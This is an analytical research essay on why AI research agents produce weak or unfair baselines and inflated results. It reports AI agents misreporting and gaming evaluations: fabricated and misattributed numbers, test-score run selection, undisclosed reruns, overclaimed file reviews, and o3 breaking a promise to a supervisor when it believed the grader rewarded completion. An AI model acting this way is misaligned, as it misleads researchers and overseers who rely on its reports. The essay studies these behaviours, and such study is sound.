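The trivial predictor gives a constant answer, such as the average of the training data, or follows a simple fixed rule. A baseline has a strength of 0 if it does no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 if it equals the published method. In one task, predicting finger forces from neural recordings, the trivial predictor had an error of 5.59 and the published method 1.95, a gap of 3.64. A baseline with an error of 2.13 would close 3.46 of that gap, so its strength would be 0.95.

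The median strength across the 36 tasks was 0.955 and the mean was 0.857. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline equalled or beat the published method. The program crashed without making predictions in 23 of the 180 attempts. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 0.796 but leaves the median unchanged. The six tasks with a median strength below 0.5 all supplied raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of a ready-made table of features, although the model did well on several other tasks with such inputs.

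The model could do this without the original article. In a separate test on nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 with the full text and 0.82 with no text.

If a model can build a strong baseline in half an hour, a weak one in its paper needs an explanation other than inability. This inference is reasonable for ordinary prediction tasks, where a well-tuned standard method makes a good baseline, but it is weaker for other kinds of tasks.

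A research paper often needs a comparison with a particular recent method, but Ellington and colleagues let the model use any method. More than half of the successful programs used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method with well-tested software. Getting someone else's complicated system to work is harder. In the project where Trehan and Chopra's coding agent broke the Dreamer baseline, the plan also relied on Dreamer learning from a fixed set of recordings, although it has to learn by interacting with its environment. Fitting trees to a table would not have exposed that gap in knowledge.

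The model tested by Ellington and colleagues also had only one thing to do. An agent writing a paper has to build the baseline in the middle of a long project, and Trehan and Chopra found that their coding agent lost track of earlier decisions as files accumulated. This was most evident with baselines, where the agent made up new hyperparameters while writing the code without consulting the ones in the plan. A model could therefore pass the test and still be unable to maintain a fair comparison over several days.

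Instructing agents to use strong baselines is not always enough. The agents in ResearchArena had instructions to include a strong or recent baseline, and the guidelines for choosing an idea listed missing baselines as a common failure, but these were a few lines among many. In the finger-force task, the median strength was 1.01 when the model could read the task's documentation, which included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. In the nine-task test, where the model had the full article but not that instruction, the strength was 0.15.

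Ellington and colleagues compared each baseline with a published result but did not rerun the published method, so a high strength score may partly reflect a poor published method. The documentation for at least 23 of the 36 tasks stated the published score, and the model may have seen some of the data in training. Ellington and colleagues also tested only one model, which is newer than most of the models behind the audited papers.

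### More compute

An agent that used weak baselines because it ran out of time should build better ones when it has more. Ellington and colleagues tried this on nine tasks, some of them from the main set:

| Effort | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 30-minute limit | 0.88 |
| One attempt, 150-minute limit | 0.88 |
| Best of five attempts, chosen by validation score | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
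| Revision for up to five hours | 0.96 |

None of the longer efforts did significantly better than a single short attempt. The comparison is also uneven because, for most tasks, the model could read the published scores in the longer attempt and both kinds of revision, but not in the other two conditions.

In the first row, half an hour on four processors achieved more than 90% of what five hours did. Claude Code spent an average of 13 hours on each of its ResearchArena papers, so it easily had time to run a baseline of this kind.

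Other evidence also suggests that compute was not the main constraint. Faster hardware did not improve Codex's review scores in ResearchArena, and Zhang and colleagues found that all three agents spent almost none of their time revising their own work. The flaws could still come from other kinds of inability. For example, longer training runs would not help an agent that does not know which baseline matters.

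Extra compute can make a comparison worse if the agent uses it for more runs of its own method, as the agents in InnovationEval did.

### Different models in the same scaffold

In ResearchArena, the share of papers that did not match their files ranged from 5% for Codex to 77% for Kimi Code. Both agents had the same scaffold and guidelines, so the difference must come largely from the agents' own ability or training.

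Part of the difference may come from the kind of paper each agent chose to write. Zhang and colleagues classified 79% of Kimi Code's papers as proposals for a new method, compared with 46% of Claude Code's and 13% of Codex's. The other 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies, and many had questions as titles. A paper that proposes a method needs to show that the method wins, while an empirical study of whether something works can report either answer. Codex may therefore have had less reason to misreport its results. To separate the effect of paper type from differences in honesty or skill, researchers would have to assign every agent the same kind of paper.

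The preference for old baselines follows a different pattern. All three agents showed it, although Zhang and colleagues did not count how often. The agents' models come from three developers, so a flaw they share probably has a common cause. Imitation is a good candidate, since the models must have learned from much the same literature, where older methods appear more often. But older methods are also more likely to have working code, so the agents may have avoided newer ones because they could not get them to run.

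### Weak baselines in human papers

Imitation is plausible only if published papers have the same flaws. McGreivy and Hakim found that they do in research on fluid equations. Of the 76 articles that claimed that machine learning did better, 60 (79%) used weak baselines. They judged the comparisons in 14 of the other 16 fair and two doubtful, and the fair ones tended to report smaller gains. Only four more articles reported that machine learning did worse, and two had similar or mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated some of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in one of them a claimed twelvefold speedup became a slowdown by a factor of 35 to 500.

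The articles also reported mostly positive results. In a wider random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned a positive or negative experimental result. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 articles using a type of neural network known to be slower than conventional solvers on these problems. Only 8% of those abstracts compared its speed with a conventional solver's, while 80% of the abstracts that claimed to beat a conventional solver made the comparison. A language model trained on such papers would learn that authors mention this comparison mainly when it favors their method.

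An earlier study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), found similar problems in research on recommender systems. The researchers examined 18 neural methods presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They tuned several simple methods, trying 35 settings for each, and found that these could often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

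Weak baselines can spread from one paper to the next. Several later papers used a method called neural collaborative filtering as a state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one of its two original datasets and a linear model beat it on the other. An agent that chose its baselines from those papers would also compare its method against a weak baseline.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach also found that the code for two of the seven methods used test results to set the length of training, and that one of them used the best stopping point for each metric separately. People were therefore selecting on test data years before Luo and colleagues found AI scientist systems doing it.

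McGreivy and Hakim attribute the flaws in their field to a lack of expertise in conventional solvers, too little benchmarking, researchers' freedom in designing and reporting experiments, and incentives to publish positive results. These can produce weak baselines even when no language model is involved.

There is little direct evidence that agents imitate such habits. Trehan and Chopra found clear imitation in code. When told to search for the latest version of a software library, the coding agent skipped the search and installed a version it knew. When a dataset had unusual field names, the agent used common ones instead. They also quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who point out that published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious approach fails, so models have little chance to learn this. Neither the coding examples nor the mathematicians' point shows why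 an agent picked a particular baseline.

There is also evidence that imitation does not fully explain inflated comparisons. In their studies of continual learning, the alphaXiv agents claimed far fewer wins than they would have if they had simply copied the literature. They received equal credit for negative results, which may have been enough to override the habit of claiming wins.

### Why the human rates are not a benchmark for agents

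The 79% for human papers is not comparable to the 31% or 77% for agent papers. The human figure counts weak baselines, while the agent figures count papers that did not match their files, and a paper can have either fault without the other.

The denominators differ as well. McGreivy and Hakim's rate covers only published articles that claimed to beat a conventional solver. ResearchArena's rates cover every paper the agents wrote, whatever it claimed, and most of those papers would not have passed peer review.

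The recommender study's result is also uncertain because 11 of its 18 methods could not be reproduced. The share of the 18 that would lose to a simple method could be anywhere from 33% (6 methods), if none of those 11 would lose, to 94% (17 methods), if all of them would.

Human researchers' logs are also rarely available, so nobody knows how often human papers misattribute numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a partial check from psychology, in which software examined about 250,000 reported p-values and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. That software only compares numbers within a paper, so it would miss a consistent set of numbers from the wrong experiment.

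A fair study would give people and agents the same research problems and collect everyone's code and logs. An independent team would then rerun all the comparisons with the same strong baselines.

### False gains without intent

Errors that mostly favour the new method do not prove that the model is seeking reward. Even if accidental errors initially hurt the method as often as they help it, an agent that looks for bugs only after a bad result will leave the favourable ones in place.

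Suppose that the new method and the baseline are equally good. Each implementation has an independent 20% chance of a bug that costs 5 points. The agent debugs its own method only when it loses, always finds the bug, and never debugs the baseline. There are four cases:

| Bugs | Chance | First difference | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline only | 16% | +5 | 5 |
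| New method only | 16% | −5 | 0, after debugging |
| Both | 4% | 0 | 0 |

The expected false gain is

> $0.16 \times 5 = 0.8$ points

Without any debugging, the two middle cases would cancel and the expected gain would be zero. It would also be zero if the agent always debugged both programs. The false gain comes entirely from unequal debugging and requires no intent to mislead. If the agent also debugged its own method after a tie, it would win the last case too, and the expected false gain would rise to 1 point.

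The average doesn't show how the results would look to readers. Most papers would report no gain, but 16% would report a gain of 5 points. If only those 16% were published, every paper would report a false gain of 5 points.

The 20% in the example is invented, but bugs are not rare. About 13% of the baseline programs in the experiment by Ellington and colleagues crashed. Crashes are harmless because the agent notices them. The example depends on silent bugs, such as the zeroed rewards in Trehan and Chopra's Dreamer baseline, and nobody has measured how common those are.

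Errors can also skew towards better results when the model has no baseline to beat. In the same experiment, the model used data held out from training to estimate its test score, and the estimate was too high in 102 of 153 attempts. One possible reason is that some of the original researchers deliberately made the test cases different from the training cases.

The direction of errors in actual agent papers is mixed. Misattributed numbers showed no clear bias in either direction, and Agent Laboratory tended to take whatever came first on a list, which looks more like carelessness than optimization. The clearest bias was towards high test scores, in the selection step of both systems that Luo and colleagues tested.

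Researchers could test whether one-sided debugging explains a gain by requiring the agent to spend equal effort on its own method and the baseline, on a schedule fixed in advance. If the gain disappeared, unequal effort would be the likely cause. If the agent found another unfair way to win, reward seeking would be more plausible. Neither result would show where the agent learned to debug only one side. It may have picked up the habit from people, who do this too, or training may have rewarded it.

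### Signs of awareness

When an agent knowingly reports an unfair comparison, the flaw is not caused by failing to see the problem. The clearest example comes from InnovationEval, where the agents' transcripts show they recognised that reruns would inflate their scores.

A model's awareness of a flaw does not show what caused it. The model might have learned to look for a favourable result from reinforcement learning, from human papers, or from instructions that stressed beating the baseline. It might also recognise a problem but be unable to fix it. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's own reviewer identified serious weaknesses, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Because the agent disclosed the weaknesses, this is better evidence of poor priorities than of deception.

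The lack of any stated intent in the transcript is even weaker evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer, and others in which models misreported their own actions under pressure. An agent could therefore favour its own method without writing that it was doing so.

Trehan and Chopra's coding agent described its work as "the first ever paper" in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the results were. They suspect that training on human ratings made their models too optimistic, but learning from abstracts that mention only successes could produce the same style. Comparing how a model writes up the same experimental results before and after training on ratings would help to separate the two causes.

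### The best-supported cause of each flaw

The confidence ratings in this table are judgments about what causes each flaw, not about whether the flaw exists. Several rows are based on one or two studies.

| Flaw | Best-supported cause | Evidence | Confidence | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or poorly tuned baseline | Imitation, with poor planning in long projects | All three ResearchArena agents preferred old baselines; human papers have similar flaws; Ellington and colleagues' model built strong baselines on request | Low to moderate | Have the same model build the baseline in a separate session, then compare it with the one in its paper |
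| Broken baseline | Inability | Trehan and Chopra's agent broke both Dreamer and the new method | Moderate | Plant equal bugs in both programs and count which ones the agent repairs |
| Relevant competitor never found | Inability to search the literature well | The first AI Scientist missed papers on e-fold cross-validation under that exact name | Moderate | Give the agent the closest papers and see whether it runs the comparison |
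| Misattributed number | Inability to keep track of results | Alfaqeeh and colleagues found numbers from the wrong run, metric or experiment, with errors in both directions | Moderate | Correct a large sample and count how often the reported gain shrinks |
| Fabricated number | Inability to finish the experiment, with an unknown contribution from reward | Inventions often followed failed runs; rates of mismatch differed greatly between agents | Low | Give one model impossible experiments before and after reinforcement learning |
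| Arbitrary choice of metric or benchmark | Inability to judge which choice suits the question | Luo and colleagues found that the order of the options changed the choice | Moderate | Repeat the test with newer models and let them see results before they choose |
| Run chosen by its test score | Selection inside the system | Reversing the test scores changed which run the systems chose | High | Hide the test scores and measure how far the reported gain falls |
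| Undisclosed reruns | Selection by the agent, perhaps strengthened by reward | InnovationEval's transcripts show awareness of the inflation | High for selection, low for reward | Compare how often one model reruns its own method before and after reinforcement learning |
| Overstated success or novelty | Undecided between imitation and reward | Human abstracts are overwhelmingly positive; agents claimed fewer wins where negative results earned equal credit | Low | Have one model write up the same results before and after training on human ratings |

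## What stronger training is likely to change

The expected effect of stronger training, through more reinforcement learning or stricter graders, depends on which of the four causes explains most unfair comparisons. If it is inability, better models should make fairer comparisons without being asked. An agent that can get a recent method's code to run and keep track of its own results would rarely need an old baseline or report the wrong number.

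If reward explains most of these flaws, the effect of stronger training depends on the grader, the person or program that scores the agent's work during training. Flaws that the grader detects should become rarer because they lower the score, while undetected flaws should persist, or spread if they raise it.

| Flaw | What a grader needs to see it | If inability dominates | If reward dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
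| Text contradicts the paper's own table | The paper | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Fabricated or misattributed number | The result files | Shrinks | Shrinks only if the grader checks the files |
| Missing competitor | A search of the literature | Shrinks | Shrinks only if the grader searches |
| Untuned baseline | New experiments | Shrinks | Persists or grows |

Both causes predict fewer visible flaws, so a fall in mismatches between papers and files is not enough to distinguish them, and baseline strength is the better test.

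A better model would not by itself remove the other two causes. Training would have to override the habit of imitation, and someone would have to change the scaffold's software to stop its selection.

### Why baseline strength is hard to grade

A grader can find an invented number by checking the paper for mismatches with the log and code. This check doesn't catch an untuned baseline, because all three can contain the same score even though it is too low.

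Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes a new way to train an image classifier. It tries 30 settings, picks the best by validation score, and runs that version on the test data with five new seeds, averaging 84.2%. It also runs the baseline with five seeds, using the settings from the original paper, and gets 81.5%. Those settings suited a smaller dataset, and a higher learning rate would have raised the baseline to 84.0%.

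> reported gain of 2.7 = true gain of 0.2 + baseline shortfall of 2.5

The selection bonus is zero because the agent never used the test data to choose anything. The reporting error is also zero, since every number comes from the right run and the code matches the description. The paper correctly states that the baseline used its published settings. The agent would pass every integrity check, although more than 90% of its reported gain is shortfall.

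A careful reviewer might notice that the new method was tried with 30 settings and the baseline with only one, but would have to tune the baseline to find out how much that mattered. If each training run took two hours on a GPU, trying 30 settings on one baseline would take 60 GPU-hours. Doing this for 10,000 papers during reinforcement learning would take 600,000 GPU-hours.

Developers could instead reward equal tuning effort, which a program can count with little compute. But the agent could then try 30 learning rates for the baseline that are all too low. An honest agent could also tune the baseline badly by searching the same range for both methods, because different methods can need very different settings, as Wen and colleagues found with Lion and AdamW.

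*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes a case in which an agent changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation". The change happened to improve the agent's scores and gave its method an unfair advantage over the baselines. A paper could still have disclosed the new number and reported results that matched the logs exactly. To prevent such changes, the guide includes a written rule against changing metrics, test sets or fixed hyperparameters. The rule covers this case, but it would not make an agent tune a neglected baseline.

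### The over-optimization curve

Training hard on an imperfect score can eventually make the real result worse, an effect called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large "gold" model stood in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

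> $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the data. With a larger $\alpha$, the gold score improves faster at first, and with a larger $\beta$, the improvement stops sooner.

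Setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, to zero gives the peak:

> $d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$

The whole gain has disappeared at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance from the starting model, $d$ | Real gain, $R$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 (peak) | 1.36 |
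| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The proxy score can keep rising after the gold score peaks, so a developer who watches only the proxy score may not notice the decline. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not solve the problem. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Larger proxies and more preference data did help.

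Choosing the best of several answers follows a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Training and selection also increase divergence at different rates, so the same $d$ does not mean the same amount of optimization. A single limit on $d$ would therefore be a poor safeguard for a research agent whose developers both train it and pick its best drafts.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to selection on noise. In a research comparison, the baseline shortfall can play the part of the noise. Suppose that the true gain and the shortfall vary independently between papers, that both follow normal distributions, and that a grader rewards the reported gain. Then, on average,

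> extra true gain = extra reported gain × Var(true gain) / [Var(true gain) + Var(shortfall)]

If true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point and baseline shortfalls have a standard deviation of 2 points, a paper that reports a gain 5 points above the mean has, on average, a true gain only 1 point above the mean, and the other 4 points come from a weaker baseline. Selecting the largest reported gains therefore favors weak baselines even if no agent intends it.

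Under these assumptions, the true gain still rises with selection, but more slowly than the reported gain. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause. In a research agent, one possible cause is that the agent learns to put more effort into its own method and less into the baseline.

### From single answers to whole papers

Nobody appears to have fitted this curve to agents that write papers. Gao and colleagues' models wrote single answers to prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also used single answers, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

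The 2022 study had no clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

> $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$

The smaller quantity limits the attainable gain. If that quantity is the data, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 22%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimization worse, but they did not test any.

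Even this slow improvement may not extend to baselines. In the experiments, the gold model supplied the preferences and defined the true score, so more preferences gave the proxy more information about that score. People who compare two manuscripts usually cannot tell which baseline was better tuned, so a proxy trained on even a million of their preferences could have the same limitation.

A system that revises papers to raise an automated reviewer's scores is closer to the case in question. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), revisions raised the average score of 30 human-written papers from 5.37 to 6.53 with the reviewer that guided them, and from 5.50 to 6.15 with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had not guided them. *AppliedScientist* presents this as evidence of real improvement rather than optimization towards one reviewer.

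Scores rose by 0.65 points with the outside reviewer and 1.16 with the other, so a little over half of the gain carried over. Both figures use the best revision of each paper, and that selection can inflate them. The two reviewers may also share preferences. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. It also showed that a language model could raise a paper's AI review scores through cosmetic rewriting. Agreement from a second AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a comparison became fairer. Rerunning the baselines before and after revision would test this directly.

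### Experiments that change the reward

No published experiment appears to have changed a paper-writing agent's reward and then audited its papers. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI scientist systems, leaves to future work whether training can teach honest refusal. Experiments on simpler tasks give a partial answer.

The most relevant study is *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which trained small language models to judge whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward $b$, so a model could safely bluff when the program had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

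If $p$ is the model's initial chance of finding a valid input when it tries, honesty should survive when

> $pr/b > 1$

For a coding model with $p = 0.735$, the threshold is a reward for a proven bug that is 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer. Across two coding models, several sets of logic puzzles and a mathematics test, no run above the threshold ended with honesty at 20% or less. Some runs just below it also avoided this collapse, because the models got better at the honest task before bluffing became dominant.

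After a collapse on one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from the model's internal signals. The model still contained the relevant information, but its answers no longer reflected it, so inability does not explain the change.

The same rule shows how ability and reward can interact in a research agent. Suppose a grader awards 6 points for a claimed win it cannot check and 8 for a careful comparison that it reruns and confirms. An agent that manages the careful comparison 60% of the time averages 4.8 points from trying, so training favours the unchecked claim. At 80% it averages 6.4 points, so training favours the careful comparison. A more capable model could therefore become more honest under the same reward, but only if the grader can confirm that the baseline was strong.

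Rewarding the honest answer too much caused a different problem. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two coding models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A research agent rewarded too much for negative results might likewise start dismissing methods that work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and afterward complete a coding task that tempted it to break the promise.

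| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader wanted, at least in this task. The increase was smaller or uncertain on some other coding tests. The versions tested were also intermediate ones, without the safety training a released model would receive. A research agent that behaved like the late version might tune its baselines carefully when it expected someone to rerun them and neglect them otherwise.

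A flawed reward doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which incomplete tests had rewarded a program that stricter tests rejected. In 1,342 of them (48%), the program was actually wrong. The study attributes this to selection rather than learning, meaning that the tests rewarded wrong programs but the model had not learned to aim for the gaps in the tests. Finding rewarded errors is therefore not enough to show that training caused them.

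Fake references raise the same difficulty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open-weight models at successive stages of training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models. But the increase was not concentrated in the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and the models may simply have learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

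Naboulsi also trained a program to judge answers only by visible features of their citations. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A reviewer that counted baselines without checking them could likewise favor papers just for listing more of them.

### Are newer agents already more honest?

One reason for optimism is that, in the audit by Lee and colleagues, the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic passed the integrity check more often than their predecessors. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied also did better than most respondents expected, since seven of 11 had thought it would p-hack or cherry-pick its results.

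Developers could also reward honest reports directly. Checking a paper's numbers against the logs takes little enough compute to do during training, and Bottman and Oblomkov's results suggest that such rewards can work when a program is able to verify the honest answer.

But the audit does not show that training for honesty caused the improvement. The models differ in age, developer, training and scaffold, and a model could also pass more checks because it is better at keeping records.

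Better integrity also does not necessarily mean better baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each missed requirements for reproducing the baseline in about half of their 15 submissions, and GPT-6 Astra did so in five. Astra's lower count is slight evidence that baselines are improving too, but chance could easily produce a difference of three in samples this small.

Honesty may not carry over between tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and report what they had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open all the files, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about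 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

Sol did more work than the two other GPT-5.6 models but did not report it more honestly. It opened every file in 41% of its runs, compared with 22% and 18% for the others. When it fell short, its report was misleading in 56 of 59 runs (95%), about as often as theirs. Its cleaner record in the audit by Lee and colleagues may be partly due to the audit's instructions, which told agents in advance that numbers must trace to the logs. Smyth and colleagues suggest that rewards for apparent success may lead to overclaiming, but they did not test this, and their study did not include Astra or Opus 5.5.

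### Predictions for 2027

The safest forecast is that by December 2027, new agents will have fewer mismatches between their papers and files than the 2026 agents had on the same problems. If developers use the files in training, we should expect this whether the mismatches come from inability or from reward. The tests below would reveal more about the causes. In each, a separate team would tune the baselines with a budget fixed in advance and measure how far the baselines in the agents' papers still fell short.

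| Could be done by | Papers and measurement | Result that would favour a cause |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Tune the baselines in the released *Into the Unknown* submissions that propose a better method, and compare the shortfall between agents | Inability: agents with fewer integrity failures also have smaller shortfalls. Reward: integrity improves but shortfall does not. This is weak evidence because the agents differ in many ways |
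| June 2027 | Have one agent write machine-learning papers with 5 attempts per method, then with 50, and rerun each winner with fresh seeds | Selection: the reported gain grows with the number of attempts, and the reruns remove the increase |
| December 2027 | Have one agent write papers in several fields, including fluid simulation, where human baselines are often weak | Imitation: the shortfall is largest where human papers have the weakest baselines, although the agent can build strong ones on request |
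| December 2027 | Train copies of one model to write machine-learning papers, using a grader that sees only the paper, one that also checks the files, and one that also reruns tuned baselines | Inability: the shortfall shrinks by a similar amount with all three graders. Reward: checking the files reduces mismatches, but only rerunning the baselines reduces the shortfall |
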